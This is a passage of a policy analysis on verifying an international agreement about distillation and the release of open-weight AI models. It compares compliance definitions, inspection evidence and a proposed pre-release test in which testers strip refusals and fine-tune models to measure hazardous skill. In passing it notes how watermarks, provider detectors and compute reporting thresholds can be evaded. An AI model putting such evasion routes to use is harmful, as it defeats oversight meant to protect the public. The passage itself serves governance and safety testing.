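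Under the third definition, inspectors would examine open-weight models from every country and try to trace them to a teacher. A pass would mean only that nobody had found a trace. Ordinary fine-tuning can hide a watermark almost completely, so a state might pass just because a foreign developer had trained its model a little longer. A state would also be more likely to pass if its providers deleted their logs and didn't watermark their answers, because inspectors would have little to trace. The words "without safeguards" don't narrow the definition much, because anyone can train the refusals out of a published model.

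The fourth definition requires a test of the weights before a developer publishes them. Its practical advantage is that a published file doesn't change. A provider can alter a closed model the day after an inspection, but inspectors can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and check that the developer published exactly that file. A pass would prove what the model could do with the tools and further training the inspectors tried. The check would not cover the state's sales of answers to foreign developers. A developer might also publish through a subsidiary abroad, so the rule would have to cover companies based in the state as well as files uploaded there.

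### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | What stands in an inspector's way |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and traffic records | Providers, cloud companies and resellers | Customers' privacy and trade secrets, and state secrets if a customer is a government |
| Audits of a provider's defences | The provider and its auditors | Distillers could use details of the detectors to avoid them |
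| Tests of released weights | Anyone who can download and run the model | Very little, though the test questions and any dangerous answers must stay secret |
| Training data | The student's developer | Trade secrets, personal data and the risk of lawsuits over copyright |
| Compute records | Data centres, cloud companies and chip suppliers | Commercial and military secrets |

Traffic records show who bought a model's answers, and training data shows who trained on them, but neither shows both. The most useful check would search the student model's training data for answers that the provider sold to suspected accounts. An American provider is unlikely to give Beijing its customers' conversations, and Moonshot is unlikely to give Washington its training data. A neutral body could instead compare the two on isolated computers and report only the number of matches. This comparison would easily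 find exact copies but could miss answers that another model had reworded.

Inspectors don't have to wait for new technology to do this. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this idea to training data. Inspectors could read the data on site under supervision, but the host would log their access and they could not take any storage device away. The same arrangement would suit a provider's traffic records.

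An audit of defences is difficult to interpret without a mock distillation campaign. A provider that caught no distillers last year may have deterred them all, or its detectors may not work. The audit also goes out of date quickly because distillers change their methods, so a certificate should give the dates it covers.

### Testing the weights

Tests of released weights need the least cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.AI's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. Its report is dated 22 days after the model's release. No state had to consent, and Z.AI couldn't give the testers a safer version than everyone else got.

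The test of Kimi K3 gives some idea of what inspectors can do before a model's weights are published. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July 2026, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. In principle, that left time for a bad result to stop publication. But the testers could run only a few cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on a single benchmark. An inspector certifying a model before release should therefore have the weights, not just access to a running copy.

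Even a thorough test can't show where a model learned a skill, so it is poor evidence under the third definition. This limitation doesn't matter under the fourth, because the releasing state is responsible for the model wherever the model learned the skill.

### Training data and the missing tenth

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a developer to report all its training code and data before any large run. Its article on training doesn't name distillation, but the draft counts data generation among the methods of creating a model, and large runs could use only methods on an approved list. The parties could presumably leave distillation from another company's closed model off that list.

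It is hard to know whether the report is complete. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify compliance with a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily with a rule covering all of it, because a developer could break that rule using very little computing power. Distilled answers would easily fit into the unverified tenth. By the earlier estimate, the answers in Anthropic's February report amounted to about 0.2% of V3's pretraining text.

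If a developer disclosed everything, sampling would work quite well. If distilled answers made up 0.2% of the examples, a random sample of 1,500 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The inspector would still have to recognise it, and then find out whether the developer had collected it or bought it in good faith.

If a developer refused to show its data, the inspector could at least report the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI agreement could let its inspectors do the same. Inspectors could also get information from the developer's staff through interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. An engineer who prepared the training set knows which model wrote it. But a handful of people can distil a model, and a group that small can keep it secret.

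### Why compute records miss distillation

Proposals for international AI agreements have focused on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their measures into more than 30 kinds, from satellite surveillance to kill-switches. None of the measures restricts the answers that a provider sells through its API. The closest is licensing for developers or users, which two of the eight proposals include.

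Chip records are good evidence of pretraining, which needs thousands of chips for months. They are poor evidence of distillation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer must report a training run only if it takes more than 10²² operations. By the formula used for the European threshold, training a model like V3 on 32 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations.

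The developer could therefore distil on that scale without telling anyone. It would have to report a run on 400 billion tokens, the top of the earlier range, but that run would still be just below the draft's cap of 10²³ on further training of an existing model. The draft's thresholds may suit its purpose of preventing superintelligence, but a weapons-assistance prohibition would need something else.

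Lower thresholds would catch more distillers but would be much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computing power, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden chips. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, and a distiller can work with a few hundred chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how a developer could avoid reporting a large training run by splitting it among clusters too small to declare, though a distiller would seldom need to do this.

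Some distillation also happens inside one company. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a large teacher model, never launches it, and sells only a student model that falls below the compute threshold. Inspectors who checked only the released models would miss the teacher. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, existing measures overlook some uses of computing power that matter for a model's performance, including distillation and synthetic data generation.

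*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that would certify compliance through mechanisms built into chips and audit disputed results. Such chips might one day record which data a developer used, but the record couldn't show whether a person, the developer's own model or Claude had written that data.

### The four-state case under each definition

In the earlier four-state case, a provider in A sold harmless answers through a reseller in C, a developer in B trained an open-weight model on them, and a man in D used the model for help in making nerve gas. The table gives A's result under each definition, first with a careless provider and then with a careful one that the reseller still deceived.

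| Definition | A's provider never looked for bulk collection | A's provider took every reasonable measure |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibited help | Passes, though the capability has spread | Passes, though the capability has spread |
| Reasonable care as well | Fails | Passes, though the capability has spread |
| No traceable capability | Fails if inspectors trace the student to A's provider, otherwise passes | Fails if inspectors trace it, for something A could not prevent |
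| Own releases only | Passes, though the capability has spread | Passes, though the capability has spread |

Only the second definition distinguishes the careless provider from the careful one. Under the first and fourth, A passes either way, so it has no reason to improve its provider's defences. Under the third, A's result depends on how much the developer in B fine-tuned the model before publishing it. A could fail again if a developer in a fifth state distilled B's model and the trace survived.

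A could be sure of meeting the third definition only by banning the sale of answers to the public, as it would also have to do under the widest promise considered earlier.

The second definition is the fairest to A, but a pass under it does not protect the people in D. By the time anyone inspected A's provider, the model was already on the man's computer. The last chance to keep it from him was in B, before the model was published. Under the fourth definition, the test would take place at that point if B had accepted the definition too.

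### Care in one state and a test in the other

The strongest arrangement combines the second and fourth definitions. Every state would require its providers to take reasonable care against unauthorised distillation, and would test its developers' strongest open-weight models before publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly suggests, as a second line of defence, limiting the spread of models that could automate AI research through better company security, rules and international norms on releasing weights, and company policies against proliferation.

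The release test could work as follows.

1. The developer gives the weights to a testing body some weeks before publication. Hassabis has proposed up to 30 days for American models.
2. The testers train away the refusals and measure how much the model can help with prohibited tasks.
3. They fine-tune it on material that a determined user could get, including harmless answers from the best closed models, and measure again.
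4. The developer may publish if the highest score stays far enough below a line that the states have agreed.

The second step goes further than CAISI did with GLM-5.2, since CAISI left the model's refusals in place. The third step is necessary because fine-tuning on harmless answers can add dangerous skill, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found, and a user can do this fine-tuning as easily as a developer.

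In the four-state case, this test would have given B a chance to find the chemistry skill before the man in D could download the model. A could have helped by telling B that someone had been collecting chemistry answers in bulk, so the testers knew where to look. Neither duty would require proof that B's model had learned from A's, and the release test would work without either government opening its companies' records to the other. The two governments would have to agree on the test, and each would want some assurance that the other ran it honestly. Joint testing teams could provide that, or a third state could repeat the test.

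Compliance would depend mostly on the release test. If the test were perfect, A's care would hardly matter, because a dangerous model would stay unpublished no matter whose model it had learned from. The test won't be perfect, so A's care is still useful for delaying the models that get past it. But states should probably not accept very burdensome restrictions on ordinary customers for that delay until somebody has measured how long it would be.

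Thirty days should be enough for cyber tests, judging by how quickly CAISI published its results, but it is too short for experiments on whether a model helps people with little laboratory experience. For chemistry and biology, the testers would have to rely on written answers, which are much weaker evidence of real danger, so the certificate should be correspondingly limited.

### What could defeat the combined scheme

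A releasing state may refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state, using sanctions if necessary. That is optimistic even for their own treaty, which can deny chips to states outside it. Such a coalition would offer less protection against published weights, because a single capable developer in one state outside it would be enough to make a dangerous model available everywhere. For now, though, the strongest open-weight models come mainly from Chinese and American developers, so an agreement between those two countries would cover much of the danger.

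China might have reasons to accept. It was reportedly considering curbs on foreign access to its models, which suggests that it shares the concern about hacking. A test that also applied to American releases would also be easier to defend at home than a list of American demands. But open models have brought Chinese companies customers and influence abroad, and Beijing might suspect that the test was meant to hold those companies back.

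If a state stayed out, the others could stop their own cloud companies from hosting its untested models. The former State Department official writing in Just Security describes an existing Commerce Department programme that could do this in the United States. The large hosts should be easy to identify, because K3's licence already requires companies that sell access to AI models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Blocking hosting would reduce the developer's income, but it wouldn't stop the man in D from downloading the file.

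Tests can also miss skills that someone adds later. A model that passes in January may become dangerous in June, when a better teacher or a new training method is available. The state can't take back the weights, so a certificate with an expiry date would be of little use. The states could instead leave a margin. Suppose they set the limit at 50 points on a test of hazardous chemistry, and outsiders have raised earlier models' scores by as much as 12 points above the testers' best result. A new model should then pass only if the testers can't get it above 38. The margin would have to be based on experience with earlier models, and nobody has collected that evidence systematically.

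The cap on further training in the draft by Scher and colleagues would not close this gap. Training a model like V3 on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each (10 million tokens in total) takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/4,000 of the amount a developer would have to report.

The scheme would not stop people from using weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that stopping them isn't feasible, and would try only to limit large modifications. Anyone can now keep K3, GLM-5.2 and other public models, improve them and use them as teachers, so a man in D might not need a new model.

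Developers would then argue that refusing a new release is pointless if the model is hardly more dangerous than those already public. The argument is fair in a single case, but accepting it every time would gradually weaken the rule. If each new model could be 5% more capable than the best public one, ten releases would raise the capability of public models by 63%. To prevent this, states would have to agree on a fixed limit while public models were still below it. For cyberattacks on small, weakly defended networks, K3 may already have passed the limit some states would have wanted.
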